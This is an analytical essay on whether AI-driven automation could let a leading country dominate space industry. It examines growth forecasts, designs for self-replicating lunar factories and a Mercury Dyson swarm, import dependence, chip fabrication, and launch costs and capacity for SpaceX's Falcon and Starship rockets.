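Most economists expect much slower growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) project that accelerating automation will raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with constant growth. They attribute this to what they call weak links. Production involves many complementary tasks, so doing some of them much faster helps only until the slow ones hold up the rest. For example, a company that uses AI to design a bridge in a minute still has to wait for workers to pour the concrete.

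In the US data since 1950, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth came largely from automating more tasks, which took decades. They estimated the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT. They describe the draft as very preliminary and expect the numbers to change.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth rises to at least 5% a year in every scenario. In one scenario, machines eventually take over every task and growth becomes explosive. In another, people permanently keep a few tasks, and growth eventually falls back to the rate at which they get better at them. At a steady 5% a year, the economy would take about 164 years to grow 3,000-fold. Other economists expect less growth in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity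 growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. In *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that previous transformative technologies hadn't produced explosive growth, though he thought there was some chance that AI would.

Binder replies that such forecasts assume AI will never do all the work, which is a prediction about technology. He also thinks a few tasks that AI couldn't do would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. He expects AI would probably be able to do the last task too by then.

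But a 20-fold increase is only 4.3 doublings. For the economy to grow 3,000-fold on the same reasoning, people could still be doing no more than about one task in 3,000. So even if Binder is right about the first few years, weak links could stop growth well before Earth's physical limits do. Governments might also slow growth, though Binder doubts they could stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

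Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, but the proposal to industrialize space already assumes nearly full automation. Binder's figures are therefore a better guide here than forecasts that assume such automation won't happen.

### Would growth on Earth settle the contest?

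Whether growth on Earth could settle the contest before anyone goes to space, as Davidson guesses, depends on whether growth accelerates. If all economies have the same constant doubling time, their shares of output don't change, however much room Earth has for growth. Under Davidson's equation for accelerating growth, a leader that begins with 60% of output has 99.9% by the time it has grown 3,000-fold. The upper estimate for solar power on Earth would allow that much growth.

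A much smaller margin might be enough. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

One reply is that a country would run out of territory before the planet ran out of room. The United States has about 9 million square kilometres of land, or 6% of the world's total. Under the same assumptions, covering all of it with solar panels would yield about 120 times the 3 terawatts the country uses now. China has about as much land but uses roughly 5 terawatts, so full coverage would yield about 70 times its current use. If panels covered only a tenth of the land, the United States could reach 12 times its current use and China 7 times, so both would run out of room after three or four doublings. Australia uses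 only about 0.2 terawatts and could increase its energy use more than a hundredfold with panels on a tenth of its land.

A leader that stayed within its borders could pull far ahead and then lose ground to countries with more empty land. That is a good reason to expand, but space is only one option. The leader could also invest abroad. Forethought expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States even if American AI is the best, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, and says American companies might buy much of this capital. Foreign governments could still tax or seize it. The leader could also build on the high seas, which cover nearly half of Earth's surface and are far easier to reach than orbit.

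The other reply is that growth in space could continue after growth on Earth had stopped. If the leader's economy had reached its limit on Earth, a rival with a space industry one thousandth as large would catch up in ten years by doubling that industry every year. After another ten years, the rival's industry would be a thousand times larger than the leader's whole economy. A leader with 90% of the world's output could easily prevent this by building in space itself. Davidson's guess is therefore plausible if growth accelerates, but the leader would have to expand into space too.

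### Space industry before or after automation

JordanStone argues that the contest in space might begin before automation is complete. If a few companies are already mining asteroids or running factories on the Moon when AI and robots become capable enough, they could use that equipment to expand before anyone else is ready. He thinks the argument is stronger if AI takes off closer to 2060 than to 2030, because more of this industry could exist by then.

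The usual reply is that early industry in space is a bad investment. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* finds that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on the ground if launch cost about $250 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 now. This estimate allows for the fact that panels for use in space can be much lighter than typical ones and would collect several times as much sunlight. Leaving out these advantages makes the comparison too harsh, because a typical panel weighs about 20 kilograms and would cost $4,000 to launch even at $200 per kilogram, more than ten times what a rooftop panel costs to buy. Without transformative AI, Forethought expects orbital data centres to provide little of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks they could make up much or even most of new capacity during the 2030s.

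Some industry could therefore exist in space before full automation. Factories on Earth would still build those satellites, so their owner would gain rockets, launch sites and experience, but not an industry that could copy itself.

Fast growth on Earth is a bigger obstacle to industrializing space early than launch costs are. Suppose a company has $1 billion to invest once automation is complete. If equipment on Earth doubles every year and early equipment on the Moon doubles every five years, then after ten years the company has equipment worth $1,024 billion on Earth or $4 billion on the Moon. It would do better to grow on Earth first and go to space with the proceeds, and a rival that did this could easily afford to overtake the early arrivals. Going early makes sense if industry in space can double about as fast as industry on Earth, or if early arrivals gain something that money can't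 buy later, such as the best sites at the lunar poles.

A rush for growth could delay the move to space even further. Forethought speculates that countries in an industrial explosion might burn oil and gas as fast as they could for a one-time boost on Earth. In the fourth part of Binder's series, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year with today's energy sources and 0.48 with solar power, which implies doubling times of 7 and 17 months. If two economies of equal size took these different paths, the faster one would be nearly four times as large after two years, so a country in a close race would find it hard to give up the faster path.

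The boost couldn't last long. The world's proven coal reserves, about a trillion tonnes, contain enough energy for roughly 40 years at the present rate of total energy use. An economy that doubled every year and ran on coal alone would use them up in about five years, with catastrophic effects on the climate. It would then be about 30 times its present size and would have to switch to solar or nuclear power anyway. A country without much coal or gas would have more reason to try space early, but it would also have a smaller economy to pay for it.

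## Engineering models: can industry in space copy itself?

The doubling times calculated above for space industry, from a month to five years, were not based on a design. A few groups have tried to improve on these estimates by listing the machines a seed factory would need and working out how fast those machines could make more of themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory that a NASA summer study designed in 1980. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a later NASA group's plan to start with much less equipment and improve it generation by generation, which they call bootstrapping. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes by far the largest plan, a Dyson swarm made out of the planet Mercury, as part of a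 study of travel between galaxies.

| Model | First equipment | Closure | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath (NASA study) | 100 tonnes | 100%, as a design goal | A year or less, chosen in advance | Up to a million tonnes of output a year after ten years |
| Metzger and colleagues, slow case | 7.7 tonnes | Rises to 100% | Roughly 3 to 5 years | 156 tonnes of equipment |
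| Metzger and colleagues, fast case | 7.7 tonnes | Rises to 100% | Roughly 12 to 20 months | 40,000 tonnes of equipment |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 1 km² of solar panels | 100% | About 8 months | A complete Dyson swarm after about three and a half decades |

Only the NASA team stated a copying time. The other doubling times are calculated from the sizes, dates and assumptions in the two papers.

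### The 1980 lunar factory

In the NASA design, a lander puts 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight and cast it into slabs for a floor 120 metres across. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor and feed the soil to chemical plants, which dissolve it in hydrofluoric acid and separate out silicon, iron, aluminium, magnesium and titanium. Casting machines and lasers shape these into parts, which assembly robots put together. A roof of solar cells supplies 1.7 megawatts. A central computer and a network of radio beacons complete the eight subsystems. Metzger and colleagues quote masses of 12 tonnes for the paving robots, 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots and 4 tonnes for the assembly and repair robots. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle report that the plant for making computer chips would weigh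 7 tonnes.

After a year of setting up, the factory makes another 100 tonnes of equipment every year. If each factory built its own copy alone, the number of factories would double every year, and output ten years after landing would be about 51,000 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) also consider a faster scheme, in which every finished machine helps with the next copy as soon as it works. The second factory then takes a year, the third half a year, the fourth a third of a year, and so on. Output grows continuously at 100% a year, doubling every 8.3 months. It would reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and 4 billion after 18, roughly the output of all human industry when the paper was written. At 1.7 megawatts per 100 tonnes, the factories needed for 4 billion tonnes a year would draw about 70 terawatts, more than three times what people use now, and cover a little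 over 1% of the Moon.

The one-year copying time is the weak point because the team picked it. Freitas and Zachary explain that 100 tonnes was roughly what four Apollo flights could land, that it fell between earlier estimates, and that some of the machines would not scale down much further. They chose one year for similar reasons, then checked that it was consistent with what they call crude estimates of each subsystem's mass and power. Binder's doubling time for an automated economy on Earth is also about a year, but the lunar factory would have to match that pace with eight subsystems instead of hundreds of industries.

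A smaller start might be possible. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes landing a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it begins to copy itself. That saves launches but adds 3.3 doublings, and the early machines would have to work at sizes where the NASA team expected trouble. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the 1980 design needs two.

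### What a factory can make from lunar soil

Most of the NASA team's arithmetic on closure concerns chemical elements. The basic quantity is the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery. For a single element it is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 104 parts per million of carbon. If the machinery were 1% carbon, R would be 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.000104), or about 103. One batch of soil can yield all the elements in turn, so the element that is scarcest relative to the need for it sets R for the whole factory.

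Iron, aluminium and silicon are easy to obtain, but modern industry uses many other elements. Each kilogram of machinery with the same mix of 84 elements as the American economy would require 2,984 kilograms of soil. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, a factory that produced all 84 would need roughly 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. The team therefore redesigned the factory around 18 elements, which reduced the requirement to 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory making 100 tonnes of equipment a year would need to process 4,500 tonnes of soil, or about half a tonne an hour. Copper is not among the 18 elements, so the wiring would presumably be aluminium.

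For all three mixes of elements that Freitas and Gilbreath tried, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product were enough for 90% closure, but getting from there to 100% took 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. They suggest that it may be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth as what they call "vitamins".

These percentages only describe chemistry. A factory can have all the silicon, boron and phosphorus that go into a chip and still have no way of making one. Full closure means making every part and every tool that makes the parts, which is why *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-complete closure the most critical issue for the whole idea. Freitas and Zachary concede that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy can be.

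Sources disagree about how much closure the 1980 team assumed. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, says 80%. Freitas and Merkle say the goal was 100% for materials, parts and energy. They are probably right, since Freitas was on the team and the team aimed for complete self-sufficiency in its appendix on chemistry. But the team did not draw up the full list of parts and materials that would show whether the design meets the goal.

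### Starting with crude machines

To avoid having to land a complete factory, Metzger and colleagues would start with an incomplete one. Their first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and consists of a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled by radio from Earth. This set can't copy itself. It makes cruder machines, which are built from poor alloys and weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals, and those machines make better ones. The group compares this to building 18th-century machinery on the Moon and advancing to present-day technology within a few decades, which should be faster than it was on Earth because people already have the knowledge.

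Electronics are the last parts to be made entirely on the Moon. Earth supplies complete electronics boxes for the second generation. The third generation builds its own circuit boards but imports the chips. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the fifth makes chips. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. Each generation lasts two years.

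The growth comes from the printers. Each makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, so eight of them running 70% of the time make about 25 tonnes a year. A crude second-generation set weighs about 19 tonnes, so the first set could print one in nine or ten months.

In the fast case, the machines work whenever they have power. Earth lands 41 tonnes in all, and by the sixth generation the industry has 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. That is 12.3 doublings from the original 7.7 tonnes, in 12 years if one counts six two-year steps or in 20 if one uses the group's own round figure. In the slow case, the machines stand idle half the time, which leaves room for experiments and for slow robots to catch up. Earth then lands only 12 tonnes, and the industry ends with 156 tonnes and 60 robots. Halving the rate of manufacturing thus makes the final industry about 250 times smaller,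 because each generation starts with the shortfall of the one before. (Metzger later gave up to 100,000 tonnes for the fast case, without explaining the change.)

The results are also sensitive to printer speed. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a generation might have to last ten years. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70% of the time, needs six months to print its own mass. The paper gives three months, which would be too short even if the printer never stopped. Printing a version of itself 2.5 times heavier would take 15 months, and adding more printers can't bring the copying time below that. Metzger and colleagues propose printing moulds instead and casting most parts in iron or aluminium, which they think would easily reach a kilogram an hour.

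Sunlight matters even more. At a few high places near the lunar poles, panels that turn with the Sun might run the equipment 70% of the time, compared with 40% at most other sites. The difference compounds over several generations. For example, (0.4 / 0.7)⁵ is about 0.06, which is consistent with the model, where growth falls more than tenfold at the poorer sites. The ice that would supply carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen is also at the poles. This is one of the better reasons to arrive first, because a rival with identical machines would fall steadily behind if the bright ridges were already occupied.

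Metzger and colleagues go further, claiming that the first nation to start such an industry would have a permanent lead over any that started later. But a latecomer that could copy finished sixth-generation designs would skip most of the slow early steps.

The electronics schedule is the least convincing part of the model. Its percentages are targets the group entered into a spreadsheet, and no calculation shows how a lunar workshop would progress from making resistors to making lithography machines in a few two-year steps. Breakdowns are another worry. The group cautiously assumed that most equipment would be retired after one generation, but Metzger has since called the modelling simplistic and warned that it could prove far too simple if hardware fails and nobody is there to repair it. He would rather do the work next to a staffed lunar base.

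### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space to be made into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury to mine and launch material for more collectors. They assume that a third of the sunlight arrives as useful energy, that a tenth of that goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is usable, and that each collector takes five years to make and put in place. On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and the last collectors would start work about five years later.

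Some simple arithmetic gives the swarm's doubling time, which is much shorter than the five-year construction time. Sunlight at Mercury is about 9,200 watts per square metre, so a square kilometre of collector delivers 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that, at 9 megajoules per kilogram, lifts 34 kilograms a second, of which 17 are usable. The collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre on average. One square kilometre therefore lifts enough material for about 137 more every year, and it pays back the energy for lifting its own replacement in less than three days. Since new collectors depend on the size of the swarm five years earlier, the growth rate r has to satisfy

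r = 137 × e^(−5r)

which gives r ≈ 0.99 a year, or a doubling every eight months or so.

At that rate, four years contain about six doublings, which is why almost all the material leaves Mercury in the last four.

The result hardly depends on the energy figures. If collectors could lift only a tenth as much material, the doubling time would rise from 8 months to 13. Construction time matters far more. Cutting it from five years to one would reduce the doubling time to just over two months.

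Armstrong and Sandberg count the energy used in refining, but they assume that the machines for mining, refining and launching are available whenever the collectors need them. In practice, these machines would have to multiply along with the swarm. Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings. If refineries took a year to copy themselves, as in the NASA design, completing the swarm would take about 55 years, or about 275 if each copy took five years.

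Heat also limits how fast Mercury could be dismantled. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about this plan, the planet would reach about 97,000 K if it received the Sun's whole output as heat, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. At 4,000 K, Mercury's surface could radiate about 10²¹ watts. If half the launchers' energy went into lifting and half became heat, removing the whole planet at that temperature would take about 50 years. At 2,000 K, where much of the rock would start to melt, it would take about 850 years.

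This objection matters less to the contest between a leader and a rival than it seems to. By the time Mercury became that hot, the swarm would already supply at least 50 million times as much energy as people use today. The heat would delay only the last 16 or so of the 55 doublings. It might even favour whoever came first, because once the leader's mines had heated Mercury to the limit, no one else could mine there without exceeding it.

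### Asteroids, and a range of 20 to 60 years

Stone expects a swarm to be built from asteroids rather than Mercury. The asteroids are spread out, so their mines could shed heat more easily, and lifting material off them takes little energy. But the main asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass. Half of the belt's mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would make collectors of 28 grams per square metre, about as much as iron foil 4 micrometres thick. This might be feasible, since Armstrong and Sandberg mention films of about one micrometre with stiffer supports. But it would leave very little mass for supports and generators.

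Stone thinks building a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. His unpublished variants do account for refining. When a reader asked for the basis of the range, he agreed that he had not justified it well and that people should treat it as the subjective opinion of someone who has spent a fair amount of time on the question. He added that he didn't know whether the specialists he had consulted would endorse it.

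He also suspects that advanced robots could turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks instead of five years. If construction took a month, the growth equation above would give a doubling every 11 or 12 days and a complete swarm in under two years. The 20-year lower end of his range must therefore come from something else, most likely the refineries and other equipment that the equation leaves out.

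He says that 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, which is too low. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is 19 billion times present human energy use, or about 6 billion times if the collectors are one-third efficient. His broader point still holds. A swarm that is 0.1% complete has already gone through 45 of the 55 doublings.

### How far imports can carry an industry

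An industry in space that has a mass of M tonnes and imports a fraction v of its machinery needs v × M tonnes from Earth to double once. If the imported share is 5%, an industry of 100,000 tonnes needs 5,000 tonnes, and one of a million tonnes needs 50,000. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing a tonne near the lunar poles means launching about four tonnes to low Earth orbit, so landing 50,000 tonnes there would mean launching about 200,000, and the next doubling would need twice as much.

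The last column below shows the size at which imports would begin to limit an industry that doubles every year, if rockets could land 10,000 tonnes a year.

| Imported share | To double 100,000 tonnes | To double a million tonnes | Size at which 10,000 tonnes a year becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| 5% | 5,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes |
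| 1% | 1,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| 0.1% | 100 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 10 million tonnes |

Beyond that size, growth is no longer exponential. With 5% of new equipment imported and imports of 10,000 tonnes a year, the industry adds 200,000 tonnes of equipment a year, whatever its size. A 100-tonne seed that doubled annually would reach this point after 11 years. From then on, two competing industries with the same imported share would each grow in proportion to how much their owner could launch. A two-year head start would be worth about two years of launches, and would matter less as both industries grew. An early start therefore gives the large advantages of exponential growth only if the imported share gets close to zero.

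Five percent is a reasonable guess for the share of an early factory that would have to come from Earth. In the first set of equipment that Metzger and colleagues describe, electronics weigh about 390 kilograms out of 7.7 tonnes, or about 5%. Freitas and Zachary cite studies of ordinary space manufacturing in which Earth supplied 4–10%, including ball bearings and precision instruments as well as electronics. According to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*, the engineer Alex Ellery might at first send motors and sensors from Earth along with the circuits, which could raise the share because motors are heavy.

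The imported share could fall quickly once simple electronics were made locally. If electronics stayed at 5% of the mass and the Moon made 90% of them, the imported share would be 0.5%. If the Moon made 99%, it would be 0.05%, and doubling a million-tonne industry would take only 500 tonnes from Earth. An industry of that size could rely on imported chips for a long time, but to grow into a Dyson swarm it would eventually have to make its own. The collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan weigh about 1.7 × 10²⁰ tonnes, so importing even one part in a billion would mean shipping 170 billion tonnes from Earth.

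### Chips, scarce elements and what AI could change

Chips are light, but the equipment needed to make them is heavy. Making them requires extremely pure silicon, dust-free rooms, many process chemicals and machines that can print very fine patterns. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment in the third generation, mainly to build the clean laboratories. The NASA team's 7-tonne chip plant dates from 1980. Today, one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines weighs more than 100 tonnes, as much as the entire NASA seed.

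A lunar industry could use older kinds of chip, and Metzger and colleagues expect it to start that way. Its computers would be bulkier and use more power for the same work. They would be good enough to control an excavator, but a serious handicap for an industry whose workers are AI systems.

Another difficulty is that some useful elements are scarce on the Moon. The NASA team's table of soil from the lunar plains gives 104 parts per million of carbon, 95 of nitrogen, 55 of hydrogen and 14 of copper. At the redesigned factory's extraction ratio of 45, machinery could be at most about 0.4% carbon and 0.4% nitrogen. That is enough for steel but rules out most plastics, rubber and ordinary insulation. *Lunar Demandite* also lists sodium and the halogens, which include fluorine and chlorine, among the Moon's main shortages. The NASA factory needs sodium and fluorine because it dissolves soil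 in hydrofluoric acid and then uses sodium to turn the products into metal. It would have to recycle both almost perfectly, since replacing each kilogram that leaked would take a lot of soil.

Polar ice makes this much easier because it contains carbon and nitrogen compounds as well as water. Metzger and colleagues rely on it for plastics and rubber, but they describe it as a limited resource and want to move most of the industry to the asteroid belt as soon as possible. The belt has water, carbon and metals, but other materials might run short there. Stone guesses that a rare material for onboard computers, or argon for spacecraft engines, would limit growth before construction time did.

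AI could help most with design and labour. Human engineers shortened the NASA factory's copying time by a factor of 100 or more in a single summer by cutting the number of elements it needed from 84 to 18. AI might find designs that need even fewer, or that replace some chips with simpler controls. Better robots would also reduce imports. Metzger and colleagues find that, in the fast case, robots three times as fast would lower the total landed mass from 41 tonnes to about 12, while robots a third as fast would raise it to 83. Designs and software can be sent by radio at almost no cost. Much of the computing could stay on Earth for a factory on the Moon, where a signal takes about two and a half seconds to go out and back, but not for one in the asteroid belt, where the delay is often more than half an hour.

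The NASA factory had one central computer, and people on Earth guide the early robots in the bootstrapping plan. If AI systems do all of this work on site, however, each tonne of equipment may need more computing power than either group allowed for. That would raise the imported share until the industry could make advanced chips itself.

AI can't put more carbon in the lunar soil, and the factory still has to dig, heat and dissolve every tonne of soil it uses. AI also can't entirely replace trial and error. To be sure that a furnace lining lasts five years, engineers have to run it for a good part of that time, in real lunar dust and through the two-week lunar night. If the factories copied themselves every year, they would have to build several generations of furnaces before the first test was over.

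## Cost studies and launch records: what does reaching space cost, and who can do it?

Every lunar factory described so far would start with a launch from Earth, but the first load would be small. Metzger and colleagues use a ratio of about four tonnes in low Earth orbit for each tonne landed on the Moon, so landing a 100-tonne seed factory near a lunar pole would mean putting about 400 tonnes into orbit. At $1,500 per kilogram, that would cost $600 million, which several governments and companies could pay today. Launch prices matter much more to industries that get most of their parts from Earth, such as orbital data centres, and to a lunar industry that has to keep importing chips.

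### Prices and tonnages

Falcon 9, the partly reusable rocket that carries most of the world's cargo to orbit, can lift about 23 tonnes, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The list price is about $74 million, so a customer who filled the rocket would pay $3,200 per kilogram. SpaceX probably spends less than $28 million on a flight with a well-used booster, or about $1,200 per kilogram. Both per-kilogram figures are somewhat higher in practice, because a rocket that saves fuel for landing can't carry a full load. Forethought's figure of $1,500 is therefore closer to what SpaceX pays than to what it charges.

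The gap between SpaceX's launch costs and the prices it charges others could widen. New Space Economy, a trade publication, notes that the low figures Elon Musk quotes for Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, are the company's own costs and not confirmed prices. Without competitors, SpaceX could launch its own equipment for $100 per kilogram and still charge everyone else $1,500.

Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) gives yearly tonnages based on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue of space objects. SpaceX's Falcon rockets carried 2,330 tonnes in 2025, which was 81% of the world total and slightly more than Chinese rockets have ever carried in total. *Satellite statistics*, on McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, attributes 2,712 of 3,194 tonnes in 2025, or 85%, to the United States. In roughly the first nine months of 2026, the American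 share was again 85% and China's was 10%.

The totals are rough because many satellite masses are estimates. Fortune (2026) reports SpaceX's own figure of about 7,400 tonnes since 2023. Kadoa's figures for the same years total about 7,000 tonnes, even though they run six months past the prospectus date. SpaceX's recent share is about four fifths or more in both sources.

China launches often, but its rockets carry much less per flight than SpaceX's Falcons. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* counts 193 American launches and 93 Chinese ones. Aviation Week puts China's payloads that year at 338 tons, or 3.6 tons per launch, while the average Falcon carried 14 tons. China could therefore put several times as much mass into orbit by using larger rockets, without launching more often.

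Satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, made up 84% of what the company launched in 2025. Excluding Starlink, SpaceX carried about 370 of the 909 tonnes launched worldwide, or 41%. Its dominance therefore depends as much on its own demand for launches as on cheap rockets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that SpaceX conducts five of every six American launches, so the country's lead is largely due to one company.

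SpaceX's Falcon rockets had carried 1,683 tonnes by 14 November 2026. At that rate, they would carry about 1,930 tonnes over the full year, 17% less than in 2025. In August SpaceX stopped launching Starlink satellites on Falcon 9 from Florida as part of its move to Starship. Other satellite operators are short of rockets. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, calls launch the scarcest input in the business and says that every operator's schedule now depends on Starship.

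### Starship so far

Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. The first 13 test flights, from 2023 to July 2026, were deliberately suborbital. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) describes the 14th, which reached orbit on 28 September. One of the ship's six engines failed on the way up, and controllers briefly called off the attempt before deciding that the other five were good enough. The ship released 26 Starlink satellites and came down in the Pacific after less than two orbits.

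The next flight went better. The ship released another 26 satellites, and on 14 November, after 14 orbits, it returned and the tower caught it. This was the first time SpaceX had caught a Starship returning from orbit, according to Boyle (2026) in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights, but this time it diverted the booster to the sea because of a fuel-system alarm.

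SpaceX has flown a Starship booster twice, but it has never reflown a ship or recovered both stages from the same flight. Musk expects to refly both by early 2027 and wants "full reusability with rapid reflight" later that year. His dates often slip. In early August he planned the first catch for the end of that month. SpaceX's prospectus lists Starship delays first among its risks, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

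To estimate how reuse would change launch costs, Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build, two thirds of it for the booster, and that each flight adds $2–5 million for fuel, ground crews and repairs. The planned load is 150 tonnes, or up to 200 if SpaceX throws the rocket away. So far the loads have been much smaller. Eastmoney's *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives about 52 tonnes for the September flight. The last column shows the cost per kilogram of the same flights with that load.

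| Use of each rocket | Cost per flight | Per kg at planned load | Per kg at 52 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight | $95 million | $475 | $1,830 |
| Booster 10 flights, ship one | $41 million | $228 | $790 |
| Both 10 flights | $14 million | $93 | $270 |
| Both 25 flights | $7.6 million | $51 | $150 |
| Both 100 flights | $2.9 million | $19 | $56 |

A test flight may carry less than the rocket can lift, so the last column is a pessimistic guide to future costs, but its first row fairly describes current ones. Until SpaceX routinely reuses boosters or carries heavier loads, Starship costs it more per kilogram than Falcon. Fuel and ground operations set a minimum cost of about $13 per kilogram for a 150-tonne load, and even free robot labour would remove only part of that.

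### Could the United States have 99% of launch capacity?

Avi Parrack, who led Forethought's work on orbital data centres, argues in an interview with Tom Davidson that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The interview, introduced in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), also discusses whether the United States could use such a lead to keep others out of space.

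Countries other than the United States launched about 480 tonnes in 2025. To launch 99% of the world total, the United States would need to launch 99 times as much, or nearly 48,000 tonnes. That would take about 300 Starship flights a year at 150 tonnes each, or 870 at 52 tonnes, on top of its existing launches. US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year from the approved sites, which would bring the US share to 98% if each carried 150 tonnes.

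So 99% is a reasonable figure if Starship works as planned and nobody else has anything like it. The American share would soon fall if a rival built a successful copy. A rival that flew its own version once a week would lift 7,800 tonnes a year and cut the American share from 99% to 85%, if America stayed at 48,000 tonnes. With six flights a week, the rival would lift nearly as much as America.

America's launches would presumably keep growing, so its share again depends on how many doublings its lead lasts. SpaceX's yearly launch tonnage rose from 121 in 2019 to 2,330 in 2025, doubling about every 17 months. Forethought thinks the closest competitors are three to five years behind. If they grew at the same pace from a similar start, SpaceX would launch 4 to 12 times as much as they did, or 81–92% of the combined total. Holding 99% would require a lead of more than nine years.

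A lead this long has happened before. Falcon 9 first landed a booster after an orbital launch in December 2015, and no competitor did the same until Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, landed one from its New Glenn rocket in November 2025. New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and Blue Origin has announced a version that would carry more than 70. But the company has shelved work on reusing the upper stage, and Forethought sees no way for New Glenn to match even a partly reusable Starship without a reusable upper stage.

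China is the more important case. In December 2025, two Chinese rockets designed to be reusable, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights but lost their boosters during landing. Forethought doesn't expect Long March 9, which would carry 150 tonnes, before 2030–2033. CSET says China has shown that it is able and willing to invest what it would need to compete with America.

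Competitors will probably take less than ten years to catch up next time. Falcon's rivals spent much of that decade doubting that reuse would pay, a doubt no one has reason to hold now. A rival with good AI engineers and automated factories could also copy faster than companies did in the 2010s. Three to five years seems more likely. That is still long enough to matter, because four years of launches at 48,000 tonnes a year would put about 190,000 tonnes into low orbit, or nearly 50,000 tonnes on the Moon.

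But a seed factory needs very little of that capacity. A 100-tonne seed would require launching 400 tonnes, and China already launches most of that amount each year, although it would also need landers that can carry heavy machines. If industry in space can make nearly all its own parts, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's launch capacity could still start at about the same time. Otherwise, launch capacity largely determines each country's share.

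### What a gigawatt costs in orbit

Orbital data centres are the most import-dependent case, since factories on Earth would make every part. Forethought's study compares the cost of running one gigawatt of AI chips for five years on the ground and in orbit. It assumes that the chips and servers cost $25.6 billion in either place, and that power plants, buildings and cooling on the ground last 20 years while everything in orbit lasts five.

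| Location | Total for five years | Everything except chips and servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the electricity grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar with batteries only | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
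| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Orbit therefore becomes competitive at around $100 per kilogram. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume equipment that is 17% and 54% lighter, so they depend on progress in satellite design as well as in rockets. Even in the best case the saving is only 18%, because chips make up most of the cost.

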